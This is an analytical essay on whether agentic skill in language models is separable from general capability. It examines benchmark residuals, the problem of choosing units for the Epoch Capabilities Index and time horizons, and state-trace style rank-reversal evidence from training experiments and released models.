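The claim that agentic skill is separable from general capability needs different evidence depending on whether it means that the skill is statistically distinct, that developers can train it separately, or that it can exist without general capability.

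Agentic skill is statistically distinct if models that score higher than predicted on some agentic benchmarks tend to do so on others. Showing this requires at least three agentic benchmarks, exams on which the models' scores still differ, and models from many developers run in the same scaffolds. A statistical model that includes a separate agentic ability should then predict unseen scores better than an otherwise identical one without it. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's account of its four-ability model, does not include that comparison.

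Agentic skill is separately trainable if some training raises agentic scores without changing general capability. Correlations across released models can't show this, because nobody knows everything that differed in their training. Showing it requires an experiment that changes only the training data and measures general scores before and after. Sun and colleagues' experiment with public skills met that standard for small models and mostly short tasks.

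If every developer trained an agentic skill equally, the residuals would not change, so a skill can be separately trainable without being statistically distinct. A skill can also be statistically distinct even if no training could raise it by itself. For example, a group of models might share a positive residual on many agentic benchmarks because one style of scaffold suits them.

The strongest claim about agentic skill is that it can exist without general capability, or the reverse. Showing this would require an extreme case, such as a model that reasons like one from 2023 but finishes long jobs like one from 2026. The largest residual in the time-horizon regression, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is far too small: it is equivalent to nearly 6 ECI points, while the 27 models' scores span about 25 points. AlphaGo chooses good actions over many steps without any general capability, but only within one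 game.

Models that perform worse as agents than their general scores predict are easier to find. Base models can have strong exam scores and still fail to finish most jobs. In the Policy Lab's results, the best current models are above every group of people in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but in the summer of 2026 they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist in agentic capability. Expert knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee expert agentic performance. The human side of this comparison is shaky because it rests on a handful of measurements, and people's position on the agentic axis varied between the lab's runs.

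### How large is "large"?

Whether a residual is large depends on its unit. In the time-horizon regression, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both did much better than predicted:

| Model | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Actual horizon (minutes) | Residual in doublings | Residual in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 9.1 | 19 | +1.03 | +10 |
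| Claude Opus 4.5 | 155 | 289 | +0.90 | +134 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's residual is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's when measured in doublings, but Opus 4.5's is 13 times as large as Sonnet's when measured in minutes. Percentage scores also make residuals hard to compare. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that designers decide which tasks to include, so a ten-point gain may represent more progress in one part of the scale than in another.

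A change of unit can also make it look as if there is a special effect. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research. Two influences on memory strength add up, but the chance of recalling a word doesn't rise in proportion to memory strength, so the effect of each influence seems to depend on the other when it is measured by recall. Percentage scores on agentic benchmarks can mislead in the same way.

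Even the number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on the scale used for the scores. Kearns ran a factor analysis on 19 language-model tests, first on ordinary scores and then on scores converted to the logit scale, with an allowance for guessing. With ordinary scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, which suggests one dominant ability. After the conversion, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, which suggests two main abilities of similar size.

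### The argument that capability has no good scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing unit solves this problem. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but how the scores relate to capability is unknown. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4.

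The objection also applies to the ECI, because the distances between its scores come from the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the benchmark scores about as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). The index also assumes that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the benchmark scores determine only the order of the models.

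Time horizons are measured in units of time, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, so if capability were proportional, the step between these two releases would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Claude Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI describes the scale of its index, the ECI, as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. A commenter on Lewis's article argues that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. The regression supports this as a rough rule, with the time horizon doubling for every 4.9 ECI points. But a residual is a departure from that rule, so converting Claude's advantage of 0.87 doublings into about 4 ECI points doesn't show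 that either figure measures an amount of skill.

### What survives a change of unit

The best reply to Lewis is that some evidence for a second ability depends only on the order of scores, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks can roughly measure order. If a single ability drives two scores and both rise with it, a model that is higher on one can't be lower on the other. Stretching or squeezing either scale doesn't change which model is higher. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states the general rule that, in graphs comparing groups across conditions, a suitable change of scale can remove a difference between the lines unless they cross.

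Psychologists use this idea in state-trace analysis, which plots one score against another. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that all the points would fall on one line if a single ability underlay both scores, and that some would usually fall off it if there were two or more. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* adds that the line can never turn down if both scores rise with a single ability. If it does turn down, either there are at least two abilities or the scores don't both rise with the ability.

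This standard is stricter than the usual one. Researchers often infer two abilities when something changes one score but not another. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* warns that this pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that two abilities exist, and that many published examples disappear under state-trace analysis. If an exam is insensitive over some range of ability, its score could stay flat while a single ability behind both scores rose.

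Sun and colleagues' experiment passes the stricter test. These are scores for models with general instruction training:

| Model | General score | Agentic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters, with skills mid-training | 58.2 | 22.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, without it | 70.4 | 20.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, with it | 70.6 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, without it | 74.9 | 26.5 |

In each pair, the smaller model is worse on general tests and better on agentic ones. Rescaling the scores cannot remove those reversals. The 3-billion-parameter model's 7-point agentic lead is an average over five repeats, so it is unlikely to be luck. Something other than a single general ability must have improved, although it could be as modest as writing tool calls in the right format.

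Released models give a similar result. The 27 models in the time-horizon regression form 348 pairs without a tie on either measure. In 321 of them, the model with the higher ECI also has the longer horizon. The order is reversed in the other 27 pairs, and in 21 of those, a Claude model has a longer horizon than another developer's model with a higher ECI. No other developer's model has a longer horizon than a Claude model with a higher ECI. If the reversals came only from random error, some should favor other developers' models over Claude models.

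This pattern holds whether horizons are measured in minutes or doublings, and whatever the shape of Epoch AI's curve, as long as the models stay in the same order. But the nine Claude models are closely related, and scaffolds or effort settings that favoured them could also produce reversals in one direction.

The order in which models rank can't show how big one model's advantage is, so measuring its size requires choosing a unit. Lewis recommends replacing questions about general capability with specific ones. For example, a company choosing a model for its programming work could ask how many of its own jobs each model finishes and what they cost.
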